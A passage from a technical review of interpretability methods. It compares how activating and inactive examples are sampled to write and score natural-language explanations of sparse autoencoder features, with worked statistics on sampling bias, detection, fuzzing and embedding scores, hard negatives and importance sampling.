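Inactive examples help the explainer avoid descriptions that are too broad, and they help more when they resemble the active examples. Random text is unlikely to mention the subject of a rare feature, so it rules out only very broad descriptions. The out-of-context examples in *Towards Monosemanticity* are more useful because they repeat the tokens the feature responds to most strongly, which tests whether the surrounding text matters. They don't test whether a description names a general topic when the feature responds only to certain words within it. For that, the explainer would need passages on the same topic in which the feature is inactive.

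*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the idea to image models. Its benchmark shows a judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, a feature's top-activating images, either alone or with the images that activate it least. The judge then predicts which of two new images activates the feature more. Many images don't activate a sparse feature at all, so the choice of least-activating images is largely arbitrary. If a feature responds to red cars, pictures of blue cars and red buses would be better contrasts than a random landscape.

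Contrast examples also take up room, filling 15 of the 49 places in the prompt for Claude. Without them, most intervals could have had three examples instead of two. Including them is probably worthwhile for a feature that depends on both a word and its context, but less so for one like the Arabic-script feature, where the active text is already distinctive.

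## Random samples among nonzero activations

In a random sample of nonzero activations, every activating context has the same chance of selection, so the explainer gets the mix of strong and weak examples that actually occurs. In a binned sample, the researcher chooses that mix. Random sampling is well suited to finding out what a feature usually responds to, but not what it responds to most strongly.

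### What the sample estimates

Let $y_j$ be 1 if activating context $j$ has some property, such as containing Arabic script, and 0 if it doesn't. Every inclusion probability $\pi_j$ is $k/N$, so the expected share of such contexts in a sample $S$ is

$$E\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in S} y_j\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi_j\, y_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j$$

The right-hand side is the true share among all activating contexts, so the estimate is unbiased. Equal-count bins also give an unbiased estimate. A single sample can still be off. Of the tokens that activate the Arabic-script feature, 81% are in Arabic script, so a random sample of 40 would include about 32 Arabic tokens on average, and usually between 27 and 37. In a top-k sample, the share would be near 100%.

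The sample represents the typical occasion on which the feature is active, which the designer of a monitoring system needs to know. It doesn't represent the feature's typical effect, because the invented feature activates weakly in most of its contexts and contributes very little to the reconstruction there.

### The chance of seeing a second meaning

Suppose a second meaning accounts for a share $p$ of the activating contexts. Each random draw misses it with probability $1 - p$, so $m$ draws from a large set include it at least once with probability

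$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

| Share of contexts with the second meaning | 10 draws | 16 draws | 40 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 15% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 56% | 87% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

Forty random draws are enough to include at least one example of most meanings that account for 5% or more of a feature's nonzero activations. But an explainer can easily dismiss a single example, especially if it is allowed to ignore uninformative ones. The chance that a 5% meaning appears at least three times is only 32% in 40 draws, but 88% in 100.

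The formula doesn't include activation strength, so a weak second meaning is as easy to find in a random sample as a strong one. A top-k sample, however, contains only the strongest activations. If 500 of the invented feature's 10,000 contexts (5%) have a second meaning, all with strengths below 1, a top-k sample contains none of them until $k$ exceeds about 3,700. Increasing the sample from 10 examples to 40 or 400 therefore doesn't help find them.

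Random sampling can miss a feature's strongest activations. Contexts above half the maximum are 1% of the invented feature's total, so by the same formula, 40 draws have a one-in-three chance of including any. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 draws. On average, the strongest of 40 random contexts has a strength of 4.3, while the weakest context in the top 40 is at 5.5. If a feature's clearest examples are all near the top of its range, as they seem to be for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the explainer could get no examples about the bridge and describe landmarks in general.

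Random nonzero samples, like top-k samples, also contain no inactive text, so they can't show when an explanation is too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" scored highly under an earlier scoring method even though the feature is inactive on most uses of the word.

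### Does a TopK autoencoder make random examples clearer?

Gao and colleagues wanted features to make sense on random activating examples. They argue that the design of the autoencoder can help, and they used a TopK autoencoder. Despite the similar name, this design is unrelated to top-k sampling. It keeps the $k$ most active features at each token and sets the others to zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

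Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ contains the encoder's weights, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset and $\mathbf{z}$ contains the activations. Because $k$ directly fixes the number of active features, training minimizes only the reconstruction error, with no penalty on activations. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one benefit is that random activating examples more often share a single meaning, because the design in effect sets small activations to zero.

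A cutoff would also make random draws more likely to include strong examples. Dropping the invented feature's activations below a tenth of its maximum would leave about 4,000 contexts. The 100 contexts above half the maximum would then make up 2.5% of the pool instead of 1%, and the chance that 40 random draws include at least one of them would rise from 33% to 64%.

The evidence for the claim comes from Neuron to Graph, a program that writes explanations as short token patterns instead of sentences. It starts from texts that activate the feature and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces tokens one at a time with a padding token, and if the feature stays active, that position becomes a wildcard. The OpenAI team built each explanation from up to 16 random nonzero activations and used another 16 to measure recall,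 the share of active examples that the patterns predict. They also measured precision, the share of predicted activations that are real.

TopK autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the recall of ordinary ReLU autoencoders with the same number of features and a similar number active per token. Their precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fewer spurious activations, which is arithmetically plausible. If 40 of every 100 active tokens fit a repeated pattern and the other 60 have nothing in common, patterns built from 16 examples would predict about 40% of new active tokens. Removing 33 of the 60 unrelated tokens would raise this to about 60%, or 1.5 times as much.

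The team acknowledges that Neuron to Graph can express only very simple patterns, so higher recall could mean that TopK features depend more on particular words, not that their meaning is more uniform. The team also reports that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a clear enough single meaning, so TopK training may have reduced the problem but did not remove it.

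A TopK autoencoder doesn't apply a fixed cutoff either. It keeps the $k$ strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that this uses the same number of features whatever the input. If $k$ is 3 and the strongest responses at a token are 9, 7, 6 and 5, the feature with a response of 5 is set to zero. If they are 2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3 at another token, the feature with a response of 0.8 stays active. Weak activations therefore remain nonzero when fewer than $k$ other features respond more strongly, and a random sample will include some of them. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens, and its reconstructions were more accurate than TopK's for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B at an average of 32 active features.

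A researcher can also apply a fixed threshold after training. Gao and colleagues found that this worked about as well for reconstruction as keeping the largest activations, as long as no more features were active than in training. They also found that a ReLU autoencoder with a light penalty and a threshold applied after training sometimes did better than one with a heavier penalty. Thresholding might therefore give random examples some of the benefit of TopK training, but testing this would require comparing the examples themselves.

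*SAEBench*, a later comparison, found TopK, BatchTopK and three other designs hard to tell apart on many of its measures. It also cites a finding by Anthropic's interpretability team that most newer designs performed about equally well, and better than the standard ReLU autoencoder. The interpretability score in *SAEBench* is a weak test of the claim about random examples, because its explainer reads mostly top examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* gives a more general reason for caution. For every measure and both language models in the study, choices in the evaluation pipeline together caused more variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did.

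### Weighting the draws by activation

Activation-weighted sampling is a compromise between random and top-k sampling. It represents the typical unit of activation instead of the typical context. If a second meaning has a share $p$ of the contexts and an average strength $\bar{a}_2$, and the average over all contexts is $\bar{a}$, each weighted draw finds it with probability

$$w = p \cdot \frac{\bar{a}_2}{\bar{a}}$$

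and $m$ draws find it with probability $1 - (1 - w)^m$. The table applies this to a meaning with 5% of the contexts, for a feature whose average strength is 1.

| Average strength of the second meaning | 40 random draws | 40 weighted draws | 5 weighted draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | 87% | 87% | 23% |
| 3 | 87% | over 99% | 56% |

Weighting thus gives up some of the ability to find weak meanings in return for a better chance of finding strong ones.

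The last column matters because *SAEBench* gives its explainer only five weighted examples, along with ten top-activating ones. The language model GPT-4o mini writes and tests the explanations for 1,000 features per autoencoder, using activations from 2 million tokens.

In a corpus of that size, the invented feature would have about 2,000 activating contexts. The top examples would have an average strength of about 6, and the five weighted examples about 1.8. On average, fewer than one of the five would fall between 3 and about 5, the strength of the weakest top example. The weighted examples show the explainer that weaker activations exist, but five are too few to reveal a second meaning reliably unless that meaning accounts for a large part of the feature's total activation.

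A statistician can undo the weighting by counting each sampled context in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The estimated share of contexts with some property is then

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in S} y_j / a_j}{\sum_{j \in S} 1 / a_j}$$

This is the idea behind importance sampling, which draws the most useful cases more often and corrects for it afterwards. *Beyond Top Activations* uses a form of it to choose which inputs human raters see when they evaluate explanations. The correction is less reliable when strengths vary widely, because a context of strength 0.1 counts 80 times as much as one of strength 8. An explainer that reads snippets and writes a sentence makes no such correction, so it will tend to treat what it sees most often as what is most common.

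### Clustering the examples and writing several descriptions

Finding a second meaning in the examples is only useful if the explanation can mention it, and a single description of a mixed sample may be too vague to do so. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* by sorting the examples into groups and describing each group separately. They apply the method to ordinary neurons as well as sparse autoencoder features.

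PRISM starts from highly activating excerpts rather than a random nonzero sample. It cuts web text into 512-token excerpts, ranks them by the feature's mean activation, and takes 1,000 from the top 1%, evenly spaced by rank. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its content, and k-means clustering divides the excerpts into five groups. For each group, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation and writes a short description. If the five descriptions are all alike, the feature probably has one meaning.

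Ranking by mean activation favours features that respond to long stretches of text. One token with an activation of 9 gives a 512-token excerpt a mean of 0.018, while 40 tokens with activations of 0.5 give it 0.039. The 1% cutoff is also awkward for rare features because the ranking includes excerpts that don't activate them. A feature active on one token in a million would appear in about 0.05% of excerpts, so only about 50 of the 1,000 selected excerpts would activate it.

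To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that contain the described concept and compared them with 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the probability that a text containing the concept activates the feature more than an unrelated text does, so 0.5 is chance level. They tested about 60 features per model. The comparison descriptions for GPT-2 XL come from the method of Bills and colleagues, and those for the other models come from the 2025 study of output-centric descriptions.

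| Units described | Comparison method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 autoencoder features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column favors PRISM because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single one. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly more than the comparison method. The gain from 0.65 to 0.85 with the neurons' own descriptions is evidence that those descriptions fit. For sparse autoencoder features, there is no clear gain even with five attempts.

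The team also varied the number of clusters for GPT-2 XL. With one cluster, the explainer receives the 20 strongest of the 1,000 excerpts, which is close to a top-k sample, and its single description scored 0.75. With five clusters, the best description scored 0.85, but the average fell to 0.65. With ten, the best scored 0.88 and the average was 0.61. More clusters therefore produce at least one better description along with several poorer ones, and a user who doesn't know which description is best may be worse off than with one cluster.

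Widening the selection from the top 1% of excerpts to the top 25% left the scores unchanged, at 0.85 for the best description and 0.65 on average. Selecting from any of the three lower quarters reduced the best score to between 0.69 and 0.74, not far above the 0.65 for borrowed descriptions. The lower quarters may still be meaningful, because the test scores descriptions higher when they produce strong activations, which puts an accurate description of what activates a neuron weakly at a disadvantage.

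Clusters can also separate examples that belong together. The descriptions of one GPT-2 Small feature included a person's name containing "ib" for one cluster, and IBM and cystic fibrosis for another. All three contain "ib", so the feature may simply respond to that string. The embedding model represents what a text is about, so it would place a technology company and a lung disease far from a personal name. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters can't guarantee that the descriptions cover every important concept.

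The clustering step does not require strong examples, so a researcher could apply it to a random nonzero sample. Among 1,000 random contexts, a meaning with a 5% share would supply about 50, which might be enough to form its own cluster, and the explainer would still read only 100 examples. The main obstacle is computing time. PRISM takes about nine minutes per feature on one high-end graphics processor, so an autoencoder with 131,000 features would take more than two years.

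## How the test examples affect which explanation looks better

Kopf and colleagues scored each description by how strongly text that matches it activates the feature, which puts descriptions of weak activations at a disadvantage. Other tests have biases too, because the researcher has to choose the test examples as well as those shown to the explainer.

### Keeping the test examples separate

The test should not include any snippet the explainer has read. Otherwise an explanation can score well just by describing those snippets. Suppose an explanation fits all 40 activating snippets the explainer read but only half of the feature's other activating snippets. On a test of 100 new activating snippets, the scorer would recognise about 50. If the original 40 replaced 40 of the new ones, it would recognise about 70.

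Testing explanations on the same examples used to write them can also distort a comparison between sampling rules. The 40 strongest contexts usually resemble each other, so a short explanation can often fit all of them, while 40 random contexts are more varied. Reusing the examples would therefore help the top-k explanation more than the one written from random contexts.

Removing the explainer's snippets from the test isn't enough if the corpus contains copies of them or if windows overlap. It is safer to remove duplicates, split the documents into two groups, and draw the explainer's examples from one group and the test examples from the other.

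### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons, tests predictions token by token. The scorer reads the explanation and a text, and predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the true ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

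The sums run over all tokens in the test, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In detection scoring, the scorer reads the explanation and a few unmarked snippets, then decides whether each snippet activates the feature. In its July 2024 post, EleutherAI used five activating contexts from each decile and 20 random inactive contexts for each feature, and showed them to the scorer five at a time in mixed order. With 50 active and 20 inactive contexts, a scorer that always answers "active" would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives that scorer 0.5 because it averages sensitivity (the share of active contexts correctly identified) and specificity (the share of inactive contexts correctly identified).

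Fuzzing tests whether the explanation identifies the right tokens. The scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked and classifies each snippet as correctly or incorrectly marked. EleutherAI took seven activating snippets from each decile, marked the active tokens in five of them, and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The number of wrong marks matched the average number of correct ones, so the scorer couldn't identify the incorrectly marked snippets by counting marks.

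An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, the feature that responds to "the" only in text about machine learning might be explained as "the word 'the'". This should do well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token in every activating context. But most 32-token English snippets contain "the", so in a detection test the scorer would also mark most of the inactive contexts as active. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

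Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of 81 explanations, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. This supports fuzzing as a general check, but the raters judged how well an explanation fits a given text, so their ratings don't measure whether it also fits a lot of inactive text. In the earlier experiments by EleutherAI, the scorer did very poorly on wrongly marked snippets, so high fuzzing scores may come mostly from recognising the correctly marked ones.

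### Why researchers mix top and random contexts

Paulo and colleagues estimate that for 100 contexts, the scorer must process about 105,000 tokens in simulation, even with the more efficient of two methods, compared with 17,000 in detection and 20,000 in fuzzing. Researchers who use simulation therefore tend to test each explanation on only a few contexts.

With a small random sample, the score depends heavily on which contexts are drawn. For the invented feature, about 90% of all possible sets of ten random activating contexts contain no activation above half the maximum. In the other 10%, a single context above that level can dominate the correlation. Top-and-random scoring reduces this variation by including some of the strongest contexts in every test, along with some random activating ones, for instance five of each.

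This method reduces variance with little compute, but Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces bias. Suppose each of the ten test contexts has 32 tokens, one of which is active. The active token has an activation of 7 in the five top contexts and 1 in the five random ones. The scorer predicts the same activation wherever the explanation fits and zero elsewhere. An explanation that fits only the top contexts then scores 0.99, while one that correctly identifies the active token in all ten scores 0.80. The broader explanation scores lower because the scorer predicts the weak activations as strong ones.

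Changing the sample doesn't fully solve this, because correlation itself gives more weight to large activations. If the test has one context from each decile, each at its decile's average strength, an explanation that fits only the top-decile context scores 0.76, while one that fits all ten scores 0.72. In a detection test on the same contexts, the scorer would recognise one of the ten with the narrow explanation and all ten with the broad one.

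A scorer that also predicted the right strengths would do best with the broad explanation on any of these tests. But a short explanation rarely specifies how strongly a feature responds to each kind of text, so the scorer often has to guess these strengths.

### Drawing the same number from every decile

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should mainly distinguish active contexts from inactive ones, because most of the variation in a sparse feature comes from whether it is active at all. In their main comparisons, they tested each explanation on 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones. Sampling equally from each decile, as with equal-count bins for the explainer, gives an unbiased estimate of the explanation's sensitivity over all activating contexts.

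The choice of active test contexts can change which explanation looks better. In an invented example, a narrow explanation fits only the strongest tenth of a feature's activating contexts and no inactive ones. A broad explanation fits 80% of activating contexts at every strength, but also 2% of inactive ones.

| Active test contexts | Sensitivity, narrow | Sensitivity, broad | Balanced accuracy, narrow | Balanced accuracy, broad |
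|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 100% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Half strongest, half random | 55% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Equal numbers from every decile | 10% | 80% | 0.55 | 0.89 |

The narrow explanation scores better on the test with strong activations and worse on the other two, although the explanations are the same in all three tests. Paulo and colleagues note that testing only on the most activating contexts would not have revealed the weakness they found in explanations based on top examples.

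A decile test is biased too. It favors explanations written from random or decile samples, because matching the explainer's examples to the test examples should raise scores, as EleutherAI acknowledges. The test also barely penalizes errors about the strongest activations. Only 1% of the invented feature's contexts lie above half the maximum, so an explanation that fails on all of them loses one percentage point of sensitivity and half a point of balanced accuracy. Failing on those contexts is serious if someone wants a name for the feature, but probably unimportant for a monitoring system that reacts to every activation.

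Reporting sensitivity separately for each decile would help with both problems, because readers could then weight the deciles to suit their purpose. But the top decile covers such a wide range of activation strengths that it needs to be split further.

### The fourteen test windows in *SAEBench*

*SAEBench* tests an explanation on 14 windows: two top-activating ones, two activation-weighted ones and ten random ones from the corpus. The scorer predicts which windows activate the feature, and the score is the share it classifies correctly. If all ten random windows are inactive, a scorer that marks no window as active gets 10 of 14 right, for a score of 0.71.

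This test separates the two explanations above much less than the decile test does. The scorer would on average classify about 12.7 windows correctly with the narrow explanation and 13 with the broad one, for scores of about 0.90 and 0.93. The narrow explanation does well because half of the active windows are top examples and the ten inactive windows count for more than two-thirds of the score. With only fourteen windows, a single mistake lowers the score by 0.07, so averages over hundreds of features are more informative than the score for one feature.

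### Base rates and false alarms

A detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive contexts can make an explanation look more useful than it would be on ordinary text. The broad explanation has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, so its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.89. Suppose a feature with an explanation this accurate is active in 0.1% of contexts. In a million contexts, the explanation correctly predicts 800 of the 1,000 activations. It also wrongly predicts activity in 2% of the other 999,000 contexts, or 19,980. Only about 4% of its 20,780 predictions of activity are correct.

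This share is called precision. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false-positive rate and $p$ the share of contexts in which the feature is active, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The result depends strongly on $p$. If the feature is active in 3.2% of contexts, precision rises to 57%. Paulo and colleagues say that each feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts, which would make precision at most 0.4%. The 0.01% figure is probably too low for many features, since an average of 2,300 or more active tokens in 10 million implies a larger share of contexts. But even if the feature were active in 1% of contexts, most of the explanation's positive predictions would be wrong.

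Ranking two explanations by precision instead of balanced accuracy can also reverse their order. An explanation with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.0005 has a balanced accuracy of only 0.75. But if the feature is active in 0.1% of contexts, about half of the explanation's positive predictions are correct. That makes it more useful for searching a large corpus for examples of the feature than an explanation with higher balanced accuracy but lower precision.

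A hundred inactive contexts are too few to tell these explanations apart reliably for one feature. An explanation with a false-positive rate of 0.02 produces two false positives on average but none in 13% of tests, while one with a rate of 0.0005 produces none in 95% of tests. Measuring the lower rate with any accuracy would take tens of thousands of inactive contexts, or a better way to choose them.

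### Hard negatives

A hard negative is an inactive context chosen because it resembles activating ones. For a feature that responds to "stop" only after words such as "don't" or "won't", EleutherAI contrasts two faulty explanations, "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow. Activating contexts that contain "won't stop" show that the second is too narrow. A test can show that the first is too broad only if it includes inactive contexts with other uses of "stop", which are rare in a random sample.

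One way to find such contexts is to take text that activates a feature with a similar decoder direction. EleutherAI tried this, but its method didn't fully account for features that are active together. A passage that activates both features isn't a negative example, so a program must first check that the feature under test is inactive. The post also suggests replacing active tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature, or searching for text whose embedding is close to that of the explanation.

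Comparing neighbouring features can expose a mistake in an explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present *DECODE*, a visual tool for checking automatic explanations, which three experts used on a 16,384-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. One expert compared two features with similar directions. Feature 13143 was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and seemed to cover all of them except "state". Feature 13256 was active only on "state".

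The explanation "words beginning with 'sta'" would therefore fit all the activating examples of feature 13143 and still be wrong about "state", a very common word. Suppose one in 50 inactive snippets contains "state". In a test with 100 random inactive contexts, the explanation would wrongly mark about two as active, which would lower its balanced accuracy by one point. If all 100 inactive contexts came from the neighbouring feature's examples, it would wrongly mark all of them.

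Kim and colleagues treat the pair as a fault in the autoencoder, which they call incoherent splitting, because the boundary between the features looks arbitrary. They don't use the pair to test explanations, and their detection scores rely on random inactive contexts. The two interpretations are compatible, because even if the autoencoder divided the words badly, an accurate explanation would still have to mention the exception.

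It is unclear how often this happens. After automatic labelling, the experts' totals for incoherent splitting ranged from 18 to 57 features out of 16,384. These may be undercounts, because each expert's labels included only 23% to 44% of the cases in a reference set that one of the researchers later checked by hand. Also, only pairs with fairly similar decoder directions were shown for inspection.

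Specificity on hard negatives, such as the "state" snippets, shows whether an explanation handles that exception, but estimating how many false alarms it would cause in ordinary text requires random negatives. An average over both kinds depends on how many of each the researcher included, so it is better to report the two results separately.

### Testing whether a feature activates on all and only the described text

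An explanation such as "this feature responds to Arabic script" can mean both that the feature is active on all Arabic script and that it is active on nothing else. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tests both kinds of claim in the explanations GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons.

The "only" and "all" claims need different test examples. To check "only", a researcher starts with text that activates the feature and asks whether it fits the explanation. A sample from every decile works well here. To check "all", the researcher starts with text that fits the explanation and asks whether the feature is active. Activating contexts can't test this, because the feature is active on all of them. Huang and colleagues, whose audit found the high error rates mentioned earlier, instead used the explanations to generate new text.

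EleutherAI tried a similar test on 300 explanations of GPT-2 features. A language model read each explanation and wrote ten texts that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of explanations, the texts didn't activate it. The model may have written poor examples, or the explanation may have left out a necessary part of the context. Generated text can also be too uniform. For the "stop" feature, a model might write ten sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

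Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations predict the effect of changing a neuron's activation, and found little evidence that they do. Choosing better text examples may not help with this. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its input-based explanation got a detection score of only 0.6, because the feature's effect on the output is easier to describe than the text that activates it.

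### Features that miss text like their own examples

A false alarm may come from the feature rather than the explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these causes by testing the feature without an explanation. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that the feature activates on text similar to its activating examples. Elsewhere in this section, sensitivity means how many activating contexts an explanation recognises.

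For each feature, the researchers collected ten top-activating and five activation-weighted windows of text from 2 million tokens. They put these windows in a prompt for the language model GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote ten similar texts. The feature's score is the share of these new texts that activate it. Adding an automatically generated explanation of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some explanations were too general.

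The main results come from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an explanation score of at least 0.9 on *SAEBench*'s test, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 low results may be due to chance. A feature that activates on 70% of similar text has a 15% chance of activating on five or fewer of ten. Chance is less likely to account for the 23 lowest results.

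Annotators who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the 62 new texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 that did activate it. For such features, even an explanation that describes the activating examples perfectly will produce many false positives. The failed texts would also work well as hard negatives.

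Two-thirds of the study's example windows are top-activating, so the new texts mostly resemble strong cases and reveal little about weak ones. The researchers also left out features with fewer than 15 examples, and features that often stayed inactive when the program shortened their examples. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features remained, and these probably depend less on long contexts than the excluded ones.

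### Similar scores for trained and untrained models

High explanation scores don't show that a feature represents something the language model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on untrained models with random weights. An open-source pipeline for writing and testing explanations gave similar scores to features from both kinds of model.

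The choice of test examples helps explain this. The pipeline selects each feature's active examples from text that activates the feature in its own model, whether or not that model has been trained. Even a network with random weights responds differently to different tokens, so some of its features may detect just one word. An explanation that names the word will then pass a test against random inactive text. This fits the earlier experiment in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled a model's weights and got many features that respond to a single token.

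*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that these scores depend on both the quality of the explanation and how interpretable the feature is. This is less of a problem when comparing sampling rules on the same features, because easy features raise the scores of all the rules. But easy features can still hide differences between the rules. If a feature responds to one word at every activation strength, top-k and random samples will probably lead to the same explanation.

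### Choosing informative examples and correcting for the choice

Tests that combine top-activating and random examples contain a larger share of strong activations than the full dataset, but they count each example as if it had been drawn at random. Importance sampling corrects for this overrepresentation, and *Beyond Top Activations* shows how it works in tests of explanations for neurons in image models.

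The aim is to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across 50,000 images. Having people label every image would cost about $600 per explanation. A small random sample is cheaper but may miss the concept. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 180 images has a 16% chance of including one.

Let $\bar{a}_i$ be the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $\bar{c}_i$ the label for whether the concept is present, each after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average of $\bar{a}_i \bar{c}_i$ over all images. An estimate from a sample of images varies least if each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its contribution, $|\bar{a}_i \bar{c}_i|$. An image that strongly activates the neuron and shows the concept is therefore much more likely to enter the sample.

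The labels are unknown before people have seen the images, so the researchers use predictions from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They combine the resulting probabilities with uniform ones:

$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\,p(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the same for every image. After people have labelled a sample of $n$ images, numbered from 1 to $n$, the researchers multiply each image's contribution by a weight $w_i$, the ratio of $p(x_i)$ to $q(x_i)$, and take the average:

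$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{w_1 \bar{a}_1 \bar{c}_1 + \dots + w_n \bar{a}_n \bar{c}_n}{n}$$

An image with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts one-fiftieth as much. The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection and ensures that no image counts more than five times as much as it would in a random sample. This helps keep one unlikely example from dominating the result.

According to *Beyond Top Activations*, the method needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. This figure depends on the set-up. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reported about 30 times fewer with a slightly different formula.

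How much importance sampling helps depends partly on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The *Beyond Top Activations* supplement reports the average error as a share of the true correlation, using 180 images per neuron. Importance sampling reduced this error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detects almost perfectly, but only from 27.1% to 26.8% for concepts it detects little better than chance. Sampling by squared activation without SigLIP also did considerably better than random sampling, though not as well as the full method.

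Careful sampling doesn't remove errors in the labels. The crowd workers in this study gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 images, that error rate would produce about 77 correct positive labels and 2,277 false positives. The researchers therefore combined several people's ratings of each image, taking into account the error rate and the prior probability that the concept was present.

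The study covers image neurons and human raters, so the 13-fold saving may not carry over to text features and language-model scorers. But with the same correction, a text test could include many hard negatives (inactive snippets that resemble the feature's examples) without exaggerating how common they are. Suppose hard negatives make up 2% of inactive text but half of the inactive test contexts, and an explanation wrongly marks 90% of the hard negatives as active and none of the other inactive contexts. Its uncorrected specificity is 55%. Weighting each group by its true frequency gives 98.2%, which is the better estimate for ordinary text.

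## The rules compared on the same features

A fair comparison of sampling rules varies only how the explainer's examples are chosen. Paulo and colleagues did this for more than 500 features of the 131,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote separate explanations of each feature from top-activating examples, randomly drawn activating contexts, and examples spread across activation quantiles. The same model then tested each explanation on 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

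### Scores for the three rules

The table gives each rule's median score across features, with the interquartile range in brackets. The last column gives the scores for randomly chosen explanations.

| Test | Random nonzero examples | Quantile examples | Top examples | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
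| Detection | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Embedding | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

Explanations from top examples are slightly less useful than those from wider samples (random or quantile) for recognising correctly marked tokens (fuzzing) and active snippets (detection), but they achieve most of the same gain. In fuzzing, the median score is above that of a random explanation by 0.22 for top examples, 0.25 for random samples and 0.26 for quantiles. Testing by decile also favours the wider samples, so their lead of 0.02 to 0.04 is modest.

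### Why the embedding score reverses the order

Top examples come first on the embedding score, which treats the explanation as a search query. A small embedding model with 400 million parameters turns the query and each test snippet into vectors. The score measures how well the cosine similarity between query and snippet separates active snippets from inactive ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|Z|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{z \in Z} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(q, a) > \cos(q, z)\big]$$

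Here $q$ is the query vector, $A$ is the set of active snippets and $Z$ is the set of inactive ones. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the active snippet is closer to the query, and zero otherwise. With 100 snippets of each kind, the score is the share of 10,000 pairs that the embedding model orders correctly, and random guessing gives 0.5.

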